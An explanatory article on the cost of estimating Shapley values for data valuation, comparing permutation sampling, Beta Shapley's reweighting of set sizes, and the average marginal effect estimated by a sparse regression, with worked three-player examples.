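# Beta Shapley and the average marginal effect: lowering the cost of Shapley-style attribution

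## What is a Shapley value, and why is it expensive to estimate?

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing the result of a joint effort among the participants. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which a group of players earns a total and every smaller group could have earned something on its own. Machine learning researchers use it to assign credit for what a model does to its training examples, to the parts of an input that led to one prediction, or to the components inside the network.

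Calculating a Shapley value exactly requires the score of every possible group of players, and the number of groups doubles with each added player. Two proposals partly reduce this computation. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) changes the weights that the Shapley value gives to groups of different sizes. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines a related family of scores, the average marginal effect, and estimates it with a regression.

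### Players, utility and marginal contribution

A player is the unit that receives credit, and N is the number of players. The utility U(S) is the model's score when only the players in the set S are present. The marginal contribution to S of a player i outside S is the utility of S with i added, minus U(S). Computing U(S) once is called a utility evaluation, and the compute it takes depends on how players are made absent.

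In data valuation, computing the utility of a subset S of the training data requires training a new model. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, write the utility as two steps: a learning algorithm turns S into a model, then a measure such as test accuracy scores that model. The first step usually takes most of the computation. For example, finding a network's accuracy without examples 17 and 203 requires training it again without them.

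With input features, the model normally stays fixed, and the difficulty is choosing what to put in place of a missing feature. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several methods. One takes the missing values from a single reference input, the baseline, so U(S) takes one forward pass (one run of the trained model on one input). Another averages over many randomly drawn baselines, with one pass for each. A third averages the model's predictions over all the inputs that agree with the explained input on the features in S. These different utility functions can give very different Shapley values, and the third can even give a nonzero value to a feature that the model never uses. The diabetes data in their case study have ten features, hence 1,024 sets, so an exact calculation with a single baseline is trivial. Some earlier work retrained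 the model for each subset of features, so each U(S) again required a training run, as in the training-data case.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat the filters of an image network as players. A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in the image. They remove a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images, then measure the test performance of the remaining network. They do not retrain it, because even light retraining for every set of filters would take too much computation. Each evaluation is therefore a batch of forward passes, but there are many players. Inception-v3, one of the networks they study, has 17,216 filters.

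### An equal average over set sizes

Take a player i and a size s between 0 and N − 1. Let Δ(i, s) be the average marginal contribution of i to all sets of s other players. The Shapley value of i is then

φ(i) = (1/N) · [Δ(i, 0) + Δ(i, 1) + … + Δ(i, N − 1)].

The Shapley value gives each set size the same total weight, 1/N, no matter how many sets have that size. Individual sets therefore have unequal weights, with a set of size s weighted by s!(N − s − 1)!/N!. With three players, the empty set and the set of both other players each have weight 1/3, and the two sets with one other player each have weight 1/6.

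Suppose a small game has three training examples, a, b and c, and its utility U is accuracy above guessing, so U(∅) = 0. Examples a and b are near-duplicates and c is useless, with U(a) = U(b) = 0.6, U(c) = 0, U(ab) = 0.7, U(ac) = U(bc) = 0.6 and U(abc) = 0.7.

| Size of the set joined | Marginal contributions of a | Average for a | Average for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 (joining b), 0.6 (joining c) | 0.35 | 0 |
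| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | | 0.35 | 0 |

By symmetry b also receives 0.35, and the three values add up to the 0.7 that the full set earns.

The obvious alternative is leave-one-out, which removes one player from the full set and records the resulting drop. It gives a and b only 0.1 each, because either can nearly replace the other, yet removing both causes a drop of the full 0.7. Real training sets are full of such redundancy. Lin and colleagues corrupted part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, trained models on random subsets of it, and recorded the score that each model gave to the wrong label of one test image. They could discard up to half of the data at random without changing that score. Each example's leave-one-out value on the full set was therefore close to zero, although the examples together had moved the score from zero to one.

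Four axioms single out the Shapley value from all other ways of assigning the credit:

- Efficiency: the values of all players add up to the utility of the full set (minus U(∅), where that is not zero).
- Symmetry: two players who make the same marginal contribution to every set receive the same value.
- Null player: a player who adds the same amount c to every set receives c, and so a player who never adds anything receives zero.
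- Linearity: if one utility is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of their values.

Shapley needed only three axioms. *Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, combines efficiency and the null player property in the first. This axiom requires the values of the players in a group T to add up to the utility of T whenever those players alone determine every score. Linearity is convenient in practice because test accuracy is an average over test examples, so a training point's value for the whole test set is the average of its values for the individual examples.

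Efficiency is the disputed axiom. It is natural when the values divide a sum of money, but Kwon and Zou consider it inessential in machine learning, where the values are usually used to rank points. Multiplying all values by a positive constant breaks efficiency without changing the ranking. However, this argument only covers rescaling, and changing the weights over set sizes can reorder the points, for instance when one point helps most on its own and another helps most alongside others.

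Economists had already worked out what remains without the axiom. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981), in *Value theory without efficiency*, call the remaining rules semivalues and characterize all of them. For a fixed number of players, a semivalue is a weighted average of Δ(i, 0), …, Δ(i, N − 1), with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. (The non-negative weights come from a further requirement, monotonicity: if adding players never lowers the utility, no player may receive a negative value. Kwon and Zou leave this requirement out of their definition.) If the rule is also to fit together across games with any number of players, the weights must come from a probability distribution ξ on the interval from 0 to 1. A single set of size s then has the weight

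p(s) = ∫₀¹ tˢ (1 − t)^(N − 1 − s) dξ(t).

The integral gives the semivalue as the average amount that player i adds to a random set of other players. The set is formed by drawing a number t from ξ and including each other player independently with probability t. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979), the working paper behind the article, contains a proof that explains why these independent coin flips appear. The weights define a random set of other players for i to join, and by symmetry, swapping those players does not change the probabilities. De Finetti's theorem shows that any infinite random sequence with this property is a mixture of independent coin flips with a common bias, and ξ is the distribution of that bias.

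When ξ is uniform, the result is the Shapley value, the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency. When ξ puts all its weight on t = 1, all other players are always present and the result is leave-one-out. In the game above, c's value is zero under every semivalue, while a's ranges from 0.1 when all the weight is on the largest set to 0.6 when it is all on the empty set.

By this theorem, every semivalue, including leave-one-out, satisfies symmetry, additivity and a zero value for null players. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), which gave the Shapley value of training points its usual name, Data Shapley, wrongly concludes that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant factor, satisfies these three conditions, and that leave-one-out does not. The Shapley formula's equal weights over set sizes follow only when efficiency is also required.

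### Permutation sampling and what it costs

Three players can form eight sets, including the empty set. For 50,000 training points, the size of many image collections, the number of sets has 15,052 digits, so in practice everyone estimates Shapley values from a sample of the sets.

The standard estimation method uses an equivalent definition of the Shapley value. If the players join one at a time in a random order, the Shapley value of i is the expected marginal contribution of i to the players who came before. The two definitions agree because i is equally likely to have any number of predecessors from 0 to N − 1, and all sets of predecessors of a given size are equally likely. To estimate the values, one draws a random order, trains a model after each player joins, and credits the change in score to that player, then repeats with new orders and averages each player's credits. Each pass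 through an order gives one sample for every player, and the credits within a pass add up to the full utility because the intermediate scores cancel.

In the three-player game, a's marginal contribution is 0.6 when it arrives before b and 0.1 when it arrives after, regardless of c's position. The two outcomes are equally likely in a random permutation, so a's contribution has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Averaging over sampled permutations gives an unbiased estimate and, as *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of permutations. For a, 625 permutations give a standard error of 0.01, and halving it takes 2,500. Guaranteeing a maximum error with high probability takes more permutations. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives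 a sufficient number for one point, r² log(2/δ)/(2ε²), where r is the range of its marginal contributions, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of exceeding it. For a, with r = 0.5, 4,612 permutations are enough to keep the error within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence.

The total compute also depends on N, which does not appear in that formula, because an untruncated permutation takes one training run per training point. With 50,000 points and a minute per run, one permutation takes about 35 days and yields a single sample for each point. Jia and colleagues bound the number of evaluations needed to estimate all the values to within a fixed total error (the square root of the summed squared errors). In their bound, the number of permutations grows like N log N and each permutation takes N evaluations, so the total grows like N² log N. They note that if the learning algorithm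 can add a new point without starting over, one training pass covers a whole permutation. The number of trainings then falls to the order of N log N, although each intermediate model still needs scoring.

The values also shrink as the number of points grows. Accuracy cannot exceed one, so the average value of 50,000 points is at most 0.00002. An error of 0.01, harmless in the three-player game, would be at least 500 times that average.

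Ghorbani and Zou's method, truncated Monte Carlo, reduces the computation for each permutation by stopping early. They observe that performance levels off as the training set grows, so points added late change it very little. They first resample the test set to measure how much one trained model's score varies, and use that variation to set a tolerance, since smaller differences are noise. Once the running score is within the tolerance of the full-data score, they stop training and record a contribution of zero for each remaining point.

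With a tolerance of 0.15 in the three-player game, the order a, b, c ends after a, because 0.6 is within 0.15 of the full score of 0.7. Then b gets zero in this order, and a gets zero in the orders where b comes before a. Both average 0.3 instead of 0.35, and sampling more permutations does not correct the error. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* states that this bias is at most the tolerance, which is correct if adding a player never lowers the utility. The stopping rule has to compare the current score with the full score. That paper describes a rule that stops when a marginal contribution falls below the tolerance, which, taken literally, would end the order c, a, b at c and give a and b nothing.

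The accuracy lost to truncation is known only for small problems. On synthetic data with 4 to 14 points, where Ghorbani and Zou could calculate the exact values, the truncated estimates correlated with them at 0.984 to 0.995. On synthetic sets of 100 and 1,000 points, they trained only through the first quarter of each permutation, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the untruncated one. That is good enough for finding the highest- and lowest-valued points, but less so for ordering those in between. With 50,000 points, stopping after a quarter would still leave 12,500 training runs per permutation. It would cut training time by more than three quarters, though, because the omitted runs use the most data. If training time is proportional to the number of points, a full permutation takes as long as 25,000 trainings on the complete data, and the shortened one as long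 as about 1,560.

The same shortcut works for network components, but it skips small subsets instead of large ones. A network that has lost most of its filters produces nothing useful, so in *Neuron Shapley* Ghorbani and Zou remove filters one by one from the full network and stop once performance falls below a threshold. They report that this reduces computation by close to a factor of ten.

### Three sources of error

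Too few sampled sets is the error that the formulas above describe, and more permutations cure it. Two other sources of error behave differently.

A neural network trained twice on the same set S, with a different order of examples or different starting weights, reaches two different scores, so U(S) is not a single number. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) estimated the values of 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled. They did this in five runs that differed only in the random seed for training, and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between runs, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out. The mislabelled images did not stand out from the clean ones. This is one small experiment with one kind of model, and a model with a single best solution, such as a regularized logistic regression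 trained to convergence, would not show the effect. But for deep networks, a ranking from one run may be mostly noise.

*Accelerated Shapley Value Approximation for Data Evaluation* (2023) distinguishes two ways to define U(S) when training involves random choices. The first fixes the sequence of random choices for each set, which makes U(S) definite but ties the Shapley value to that sequence. The second defines U(S) as the expected score over all random choices. This is the more meaningful target, but it takes more computation because estimating it directly means training several times on each set.

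Permutation sampling with a fresh seed for every run estimates values for the expected score, because the noise averages to zero, but it may need an impractical number of permutations. Suppose the seed alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.007 from this noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.00002, the largest possible average value at 50,000 data points, would take about 125,000 permutations for this noise alone. The problem mostly doesn't arise for features and components, because the trained model is fixed and a forward pass can be repeated exactly. Only the choice of baselines or of the images in a batch remains random.

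The last source is the random draw of the dataset. If b had never been collected, a would be worth 0.6 instead of 0.35, even though a itself would be the same. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) give the example of a seller who computes a high value for a point within the seller's own data. A buyer whose data come from a similar source can't be sure of getting the same benefit from that point. They therefore treat the Shapley value as a random quantity that depends on the draw, and propose using its expectation over draws, the distributional Shapley value. This equals the expected gain from adding the point to a fresh random sample whose size is chosen uniformly at random.

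Neither more permutations nor averaging over seeds reduces this third source of variation. Whether it counts as an error depends on the purpose. It does for someone who wants to price data or decide what further data to collect, but not for someone who wants to know which examples in a given training set damaged a given model, because that question is about that particular set, duplicates included. Kwon and Zou's statistical argument concerns this kind of variation. Across draws of the data, marginal contributions to larger sets are noisier relative to their size, which is why they move weight towards small sets.

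### A faster estimate or a different quantity

A method can reduce the computation needed in two ways. It can estimate the Shapley value from fewer or faster utility evaluations, or it can replace the Shapley value with another quantity that is easier to compute or less noisy. The two approaches differ in what their estimates would converge to with unlimited sampling.

Permutation sampling converges to the Shapley value. Leave-one-out needs only N + 1 evaluations, about as many as a single permutation, but gives a different value. Truncated sampling converges to a value near the Shapley value, and the tolerance controls how near. Ghorbani and Zou's other shortcut, Gradient Shapley, keeps the formula but changes the utility. It updates a model on one example at a time in a single pass through the data, and credits each example with the change in score, so it converges to the Shapley value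 of one-pass training. Its values correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 with the truncated estimates for logistic regression on 1,000 synthetic points, but only at 0.57 and 0.62 on two image sets with mislabelled examples.

Beta Shapley changes the weights, so it is a different quantity from the Shapley value unless the weights are uniform. The average marginal effect is a family of quantities that includes the Shapley value, and its regression estimator can either estimate the Shapley value or replace it, depending on the distribution used to draw the inclusion probability. The right test for an estimator is its distance from the exact Shapley value. A replacement can differ from that value without being worse, as long as its scores are at least as useful for a task such as finding mislabelled examples, given the same number of training runs.

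## What does Beta Shapley measure, and does it lower the cost?

Beta Shapley, like the Shapley value, averages a player's marginal contributions to random sets of other players, but it doesn't give every set size the same weight. Kwon and Zou designed it for training data. They use the semivalue formula of Dubey, Neyman and Weber, in which a distribution ξ on the interval from 0 to 1 determines the weights, and choose a Beta distribution for ξ.

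### From the integral to the closed form

The Beta distributions are a family with two positive parameters, which control how much probability lies near 0 and how much near 1. In Kwon and Zou's order, the inclusion probability t has the density

t^(β − 1) (1 − t)^(α − 1) / B(α, β), where B(x, y) = ∫₀¹ t^(x − 1) (1 − t)^(y − 1) dt.

Dividing by B(α, β) makes the density integrate to one. A large α moves t towards 0, which gives more weight to small sets, while a large β gives more weight to large ones. Statisticians usually write the parameters in the opposite order, so Kwon and Zou's Beta(16, 1) is their Beta(1, 16). *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) defines Beta Shapley with t drawn from Beta(a, b). Read in the usual notation, this is Kwon and Zou's Beta(b, a).

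With this density, the weight of a single set of size s becomes

p(s) = (1/B(α, β)) ∫₀¹ t^(s + β − 1) (1 − t)^(N − s + α − 2) dt = B(s + β, N − 1 − s + α) / B(α, β).

The integral is another Beta function, which is why Kwon and Zou chose this family. For other choices of ξ, the integral may be slow or impossible to compute exactly. The identity B(x + 1, y) = B(x, y) · x/(x + y), with its mirror image for y, then turns the ratio into a product:

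p(s) = [β(β + 1)…(β + s − 1)] · [α(α + 1)…(α + N − 2 − s)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + N − 2)].

An empty bracket counts as 1. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives an equivalent rule that needs only one multiplication and one division per size:

p(s) = p(s − 1) · (β + s − 1)/(α + N − 1 − s).

Multiplying p(s) by the number of sets of size s gives W(s), the total weight on that size. These totals add up to one and form a beta-binomial distribution. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) uses W(s), while Kwon and Zou use N · W(s), whose average over the sizes is one.

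When α = β = 1, the weight is s!(N − 1 − s)!/N!. This is the Shapley weight, so Beta(1, 1) is the Shapley value.

### What the two parameters do

When β = 1, most of the product cancels for the empty set, leaving W(0) = α/(α + N − 1). As α grows with N fixed, this weight tends to one, and the value approaches what the player contributes alone. By symmetry, Beta(1, β) puts weight β/(β + N − 1) on the largest set and tends to leave-one-out as β grows.

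In the three-player game with near-duplicates a and b and a useless c, Beta(4, 1) gives a weight of 2/3 to the empty set, 2/15 to each set of one other player and 1/15 to the set of both. Kwon and Zou's scaling multiplies each weight by the number of sets of that size (one, two and one) and by the number of players, which gives 2, 0.8 and 0.2. The average marginal effects of a at these sizes are 0.6, 0.35 and 0.1, so its value is (2 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.35 + 0.2 · 0.1)/3 = 0.5.

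| Rule | Weights on sizes 0, 1, 2 | Value of a, and of b | Value of c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | 2.67, 0.31, 0.02 | 0.57 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Beta(1, 1), Shapley | 1, 1, 1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.2, 0.8, 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Only the Shapley row adds up to 0.7, the value of the full set. Beta(4, 1) gives a and b higher scores because it mostly measures each without the other, so their redundancy barely lowers their scores.

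The effect of a parameter pair depends on N. The mean of t is β/(α + β), or 1/17 for Beta(16, 1). With 200 training points, the random set averages about 12 points, against about 100 for the Shapley value, and sets of more than 50 get only about 1 per cent of the weight. With 50,000 training points, the average set has about 2,900. Beta(1, 16) is also far from leave-one-out at 200 points, because the largest set gets only 7 per cent of the weight. Giving that set half the weight would require β = 199.

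### What is lost without efficiency

If the values are only used to rank points, for example to find the worst labels, it does no harm that they total 1.0 when the players earned 0.7. But the ranking can depend on the weights. Suppose c adds 0.25 to every set instead of nothing. Every semivalue then gives c exactly 0.25, by the null player axiom. The Shapley value and Beta(4, 1) rank a above c, while Beta(1, 4), which gives a only 0.2, ranks c first. Each of these rankings is usable, but they measure a point's contribution to models that already have different amounts of other data.

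Kwon and Zou apply Beta Shapley to a fitted estimate, such as a regression coefficient, instead of a performance score. They prove that if the estimate depends smoothly on the data and β is at least 1, the values, multiplied by a factor common to all points, converge to the influence function as the data grow. The influence function is the rate at which the estimate changes when one point receives slightly more weight. All parameter pairs with β at least 1, including the Shapley value's, therefore agree in the limit up to a constant factor. The speed of convergence is unknown, and the result doesn't cover test accuracy, which jumps whenever a prediction changes.

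Efficiency matters when someone has to pay the owners of the data. In the modified game, a buyer who pays 1,000 euros per unit of accuracy would pay 950 euros for the full set. Shapley values divide this into 350, 350 and 250. Beta(4, 1) values would give payments of 500, 500 and 250, which total 300 euros more than the buyer has. Scaling them down to total 950 gives 380, 380 and 190, but this breaks the null player axiom, because the owner of c receives 190 for a point that adds 250 to any set.

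The Shapley value is the only semivalue that always balances the budget, because two semivalues with equal totals for every possible utility are identical (Kwon and Zou, Proposition 3). They suggest that someone who knows what the total should be could use it to choose the weights. That would require a rule for the total under every utility, because many sets of weights can give the same total for a single utility. Wang and Jia rightly object that accuracy isn't money, but the budget problem returns once the parties agree on a price per unit of accuracy.

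### The signal-to-noise argument

Kwon and Zou prefer small sets for a statistical reason. They fix one training point i and draw the other N − 1 points independently from the same source. The average marginal contribution Δ(i, s) varies between draws, and its signal-to-noise ratio is the size of its mean divided by its standard deviation. If this ratio falls as sets grow, the Shapley value, which weights every set size equally, mixes reliable averages with unreliable ones.

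They count i as part of the set, so let j = s + 1. For a fixed j and a large N, the variance of Δ(i, s) is close to

j²ζ₁/N.

ζ₁ measures how much one companion, meaning one other member of the set, affects i's marginal contribution. It is the variance, as that companion changes, of i's marginal contribution averaged over all choices of the remaining members. Each companion appears in roughly a fraction j/N of the sets, so its effect enters the average over sets with weight j/N and has variance ζ₁ · (j/N)². Adding the variances of N independent effects gives j²ζ₁/N.

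Theorem 1 of the Beta Shapley paper extends this formula to set sizes that grow with N, provided that j grows more slowly than √N, written j = o(√N), and that the ratio ζⱼ/(jζ₁) stays bounded. Here ζⱼ is the variance of i's marginal contribution to one random set. The ratio was already known to be at least 1, but no one had proved an upper limit. In Kwon and Zou's simulations with linear and logistic regression, the ratio fell as j grew, which makes the condition plausible for those models. Kwon and Zou expect the signal-to-noise ratio to fall as sets grow, because the mean contribution usually shrinks.

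The theorem alone doesn't imply this fall, because ζ₁ also depends on the set size and may shrink quickly. Suppose the utility is the average of the numbers in S. Adding a number z to s others changes the average by (z − m)/(s + 1), where m is the mean of those s numbers. Averaged over all sets of that size, the contribution is (z − M)/(s + 1), where M is the mean of all N − 1 other numbers. The signal and the noise both shrink in proportion to 1/(s + 1), so their ratio is the same for every s ≥ 1, even though the theorem's conditions hold and the mean contribution shrinks.

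In this example, the noise at every size also comes from the same quantity, M, so no weighting of those sizes can reduce it relative to the signal. More generally, *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) shows that the variance of a Shapley value across datasets contains a covariance term for every pair of sets, as well as a variance for each set. The signal-to-noise ratio at each size is therefore not enough to tell how noisy a weighted average will be.

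The condition on j also excludes most of the sets that Beta Shapley uses on large datasets. For fixed parameters, the typical set size grows in proportion to N, faster than √N. With 50,000 points, √N is about 224, and sets up to that size have only about 7 per cent of Beta(16, 1)'s weight. Small sets may still be better in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

In the first of two illustrations, Kwon and Zou simulated datasets of 500 points, one for linear regression with ten input variables and one for classification with three input variables, only one of which affected the label. They measured utility on another 500 points and repeated the procedure 50 times. The signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as the sets grew, as it did on four real datasets.

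For the second, they took 200 points from each of several datasets, flipped 10 per cent of the labels, and trained logistic regressions. Mislabelled points had clearly lower marginal contributions than clean ones in small sets, but the gap closed as the sets grew. In all four datasets shown in the main text, the 95 per cent confidence bands of the two groups overlapped for j above 150. The Shapley value puts a quarter of its weight on those sizes, while Beta(16, 1) puts almost none there. Results were similar with a support vector machine, another standard classifier. These results directly support giving more weight to small sets when looking for flipped labels with simple models and a few hundred points. Kwon and Zou report better detection in the same setting, and on real labelling errors in CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs.

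### The sampling algorithm

An exact Beta Shapley value still requires the utility of every set. The closed form makes only the N weights easy to compute, and that takes a negligible amount of time compared with training models. For the utilities, Kwon and Zou use Monte Carlo sampling. In each round, they do the following for every point i:

1. Draw a size s uniformly from 0 to N − 1.
2. Draw a set S of s other points, with all sets of that size equally likely.
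3. Train on S with and without i, and take the difference in utility.
4. Multiply the difference by N · W(s) and add the result to i's running average.

The average of the sampled marginal effects converges to the Beta Shapley value. Each sample takes two training runs and helps estimate the value of only one point. Permutation sampling needs about one run per sample, because it reuses each model's score to compute the marginal effect of the next point in the order.

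Kwon and Zou decide when to stop sampling by running ten chains and computing the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and approaches 1 as the chains agree. They stop when it is below 1.0005 for every point, a much stricter limit than the usual 1.1. But the statistic measures disagreement relative to the spread of individual samples, so it doesn't bound the error in the estimated values. If contributions vary far more from sample to sample than values differ between points, the ranking can still be uncertain when sampling stops. Kwon and Zou don't report how many training runs the rule required.

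### Less noise, but not necessarily fewer training runs

Kwon and Zou call both the closed form and the algorithm "efficient", meaning fast. Their theorem concerns how much a value would change if someone collected the data again, so it doesn't support a claim of fewer training runs. The number of training runs needed on a given dataset depends on a different variance, that of the samples the algorithm draws. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) point out in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that this variance depends on the sampling distribution and the squared marginal contributions.

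Weights that reduce the noise between datasets may increase the sampling error within one. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) analyses a method that draws B sets of each size. The variance of the method's estimate is the sum over all sizes s of W(s)²σ²(s)/B, where σ²(s) is the variance of i's contributions to different sets of size s in the given dataset. Beta(16, 1) makes W(s) large for small sets, where i's contributions probably also vary the most, because one point can change a poorly trained model a lot.

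Kwon and Zou's algorithm has a similar problem, because it draws sizes uniformly and corrects for this by multiplication. Li and Yu (2024) call this method weighted sampling lift in *One Sample Fits All*, and show that the number of samples sufficient for a given accuracy is proportional to C², where C is the largest multiplier. With 200 points, C is 1 for the Shapley value and 200 · 16/215, or about 15, for Beta(16, 1), so the bound for Beta(16, 1) is more than 200 times as large. This is a worst-case guarantee, and Li and Yu note that it may not be tight.

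The actual increase is smaller, as the three-player game shows. With uniform sizes and Beta(4, 1), player a's samples are 1.2, 0.48, 0.08 or 0.02. Their mean is the correct 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.52, so a standard error of 0.01 takes about 2,700 samples, compared with 625 for the Shapley value. Drawing the size from the weights W(s) instead, and leaving out the multiplication, gives samples of 0.6 with probability 0.8 and 0.1 with probability 0.2. Their standard deviation is 0.2, so 400 samples give the same standard error.

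This second method would also train on smaller sets. Kwon and Zou did not test the following estimate, which is calculated from the two sampling rules. For Beta(16, 1) with 200 points, drawing sizes from the weights would need about one eighth as many samples as drawing them uniformly, if squared contributions are equally large on average at every size and much larger than the squared values. The average set would have 12 points instead of 100, so each run would also take about one eighth as long if training time is proportional to the number of points. Together, these effects would reduce training time by a factor of more than 60. Under uniform sampling, half of the draws have 100 points or more and take three quarters of the training time, but the algorithm multiplies their results by less than 0.001.

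Stopping each permutation early could also reduce training time. Sets of at most 50 points have about 99 per cent of Beta(16, 1)'s weight, so one could stop after the first quarter of each permutation and lose almost none of that weight. Doing the same for the Shapley value would discard three quarters of its weight. Both savings in training time come from training on small sets, so they disappear for parameter pairs such as Beta(1, 16), and they are small when every run has a large fixed overhead.

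One advantage of uniform sampling, as Li and Yu observe, is that the differences can be reweighted afterwards into any semivalue if they are stored separately for each set size. Kwon and Zou compared five parameter pairs and could have used a single collection of trained models for all of them. Averaging within each size before applying the weights W(s) also removes the large multipliers, although sizes with high weight still need enough samples.

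Beta Shapley does not make the number of evaluations grow more slowly with N than it does for the Shapley value. For a fixed total error, Li and Yu's estimator needs on the order of N log N evaluations for every Beta(α, β) with both parameters at least 1, including the Shapley value. It can estimate all these values from the same trained models, because it keeps separate average utilities for sets with and without each player at each set size, and applies the weights only at the end.

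## How does the average marginal effect turn valuation into a sparse regression?

Lin and colleagues treat data valuation as a randomized experiment. A researcher who wants to test many drugs at once could give each patient a random combination and use a regression to separate the effects. Here, each trained model corresponds to a patient and each training point to a drug. Coin flips decide which points a model trains on, so every model's score provides some information about every point.

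### The definition

The average marginal effect (AME) depends on a distribution P for the inclusion probability p. Draw p from P, form a random set S by including each player other than i with probability p, and take the marginal contribution of i to S. Let e(i, p) be the expected marginal contribution for a given p. Then

AME(i) = E[e(i, p)], with p drawn from P.

This is the semivalue formula of Dubey, Neyman and Weber with P in place of ξ, so the family of values was already known and only the estimation method is new.

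If P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the AME is the Shapley value. The uniform distribution is Beta(1, 1), so each set of size s has probability s!(N − 1 − s)!/N!. There are (N − 1)!/(s!(N − 1 − s)!) such sets, so their total probability is 1/N. Every set size is equally likely, as in the Shapley value.

Random arrival times give the same result more directly. Suppose each player arrives at a uniformly random time between 0 and 1. If i arrives at time p, each other player has arrived earlier with probability p, independently of the rest. The players who arrive before i form S, just as i's predecessors in a random order do in permutation sampling.

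The game theorist Guillermo Owen published this formula in 1972, and *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) applies it to input features. The survey *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) lists sampling over p as a standard way to approximate the Shapley value.

In the three-player game with near-duplicates a and b, player a adds 0.6 if b is absent and 0.1 if b is present, so e(a, p) = 0.6(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.6 − 0.5p. A uniform p has mean 0.5, so the average of e(a, p) is 0.35, which is player a's Shapley value.

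If P is a Beta distribution, the AME is a Beta Shapley value. However, Lin and colleagues write the Beta parameters in the usual statistical order, which is the reverse of Kwon and Zou's. With Beta(4, 1) in Lin and colleagues' order, p has a mean of 0.8 and the value of a is 0.2 instead of 0.5. Their statement that Beta(α, β)-Shapley is the AME with P = Beta(α, β) is therefore correct only if α = β or the reader swaps the parameters.

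In most of their experiments, Lin and colleagues draw p from a short list, usually 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 with equal probability. A single value of p would test only a narrow range of set sizes. With 50,000 points and p = 0.5, for example, nearly all sets have between 24,600 and 25,400 points. In their corrupted CIFAR-10 data, the score changed only as sets grew from about 10 to 50 per cent of the full size, and nobody could have known that range in advance.

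### From random subsets to a regression

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw p from P.
2. Include each of the N points in S independently with probability p.
3. Train a model on S and record its score y, such as the probability it gives to one label of one test image.
4. Write a row of N numbers, called features, that record which points S contained.
5. Repeat until there are M rows and M scores, then regress the scores on the features.

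A regression finds the coefficients β₁, …, β_N that minimize the average squared error between the sum of βᵢXᵢ and the score, where Xᵢ is the feature of point i. The features must be defined so that each point's AME can be computed from its coefficient.

The simplest features would be 1 for an included point and 0 for an excluded one. This works if p is fixed, but a varying p makes points tend to appear together. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 in the three-player game. Models trained with the useless point c average 0.556, and models trained without it average 0.304. This happens because sets that contain c usually come from p = 0.8 and so also tend to contain a and b. A regression on all points together corrects for this if their effects add up, but not in general if they interact.

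Varying p also distorts the weighting. A regression gives e(i, p) a weight proportional to p(1 − p), because sets are most informative about a point when its inclusion is most uncertain, whereas the AME weights e(i, p) by P alone.

Lin and colleagues' features solve both problems. Let rᵢ be 1 if point i is in S and 0 if not, and let v = E[1/(p(1 − p))], with the average taken over P. The feature of point i is

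Xᵢ = (rᵢ − p)/(√v · p(1 − p)).

This equals 1/(√v · p) for an included point and −1/(√v · (1 − p)) for an excluded point. Subtracting p removes the correlation between points, dividing by p(1 − p) cancels the unwanted weights, and dividing by √v sets the variance to one.

The proof that each coefficient equals AME/√v takes four steps:

1. For a given p, the feature has mean p · 1/(√v · p) − (1 − p) · 1/(√v · (1 − p)) = 0. The coin flips for different points are independent once p is fixed, so E[XᵢXⱼ] = 0 for any two points, and this remains true after averaging over p.
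2. For a given p, the variance of Xᵢ is 1/(v · p(1 − p)). By the definition of v, this averages to one.
3. The average squared error is therefore E[y²] − 2Σ βᵢE[Xᵢy] + Σ βᵢ². Each coefficient appears in its own terms only, and the minimum is at βᵢ = E[Xᵢy].
4. For a given p, the probabilities of inclusion and exclusion cancel the denominators of the features. E[Xᵢy] is then 1/√v times the average score with i minus the average score without it. The other points follow the same coin flips in both cases, so this difference is e(i, p). Averaging over p gives AME(i)/√v.

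When p is 0.2 or 0.8, v is 6.25 and √v is 2.5. The features take the values 2 and −0.5 at p = 0.2, and 0.5 and −2 at p = 0.8. The regression coefficients of a and b are both 0.14, and multiplying by √v gives their AME, 0.35. The coefficient of c is zero.

The proof does not require the score to be a sum of separate effects. Points may duplicate or depend on each other in any way, and any part of the score that a sum cannot express becomes part of the prediction error. Random variation between training runs is also included in that error, so the method can train once on each set and still estimate the AME of the expected score.

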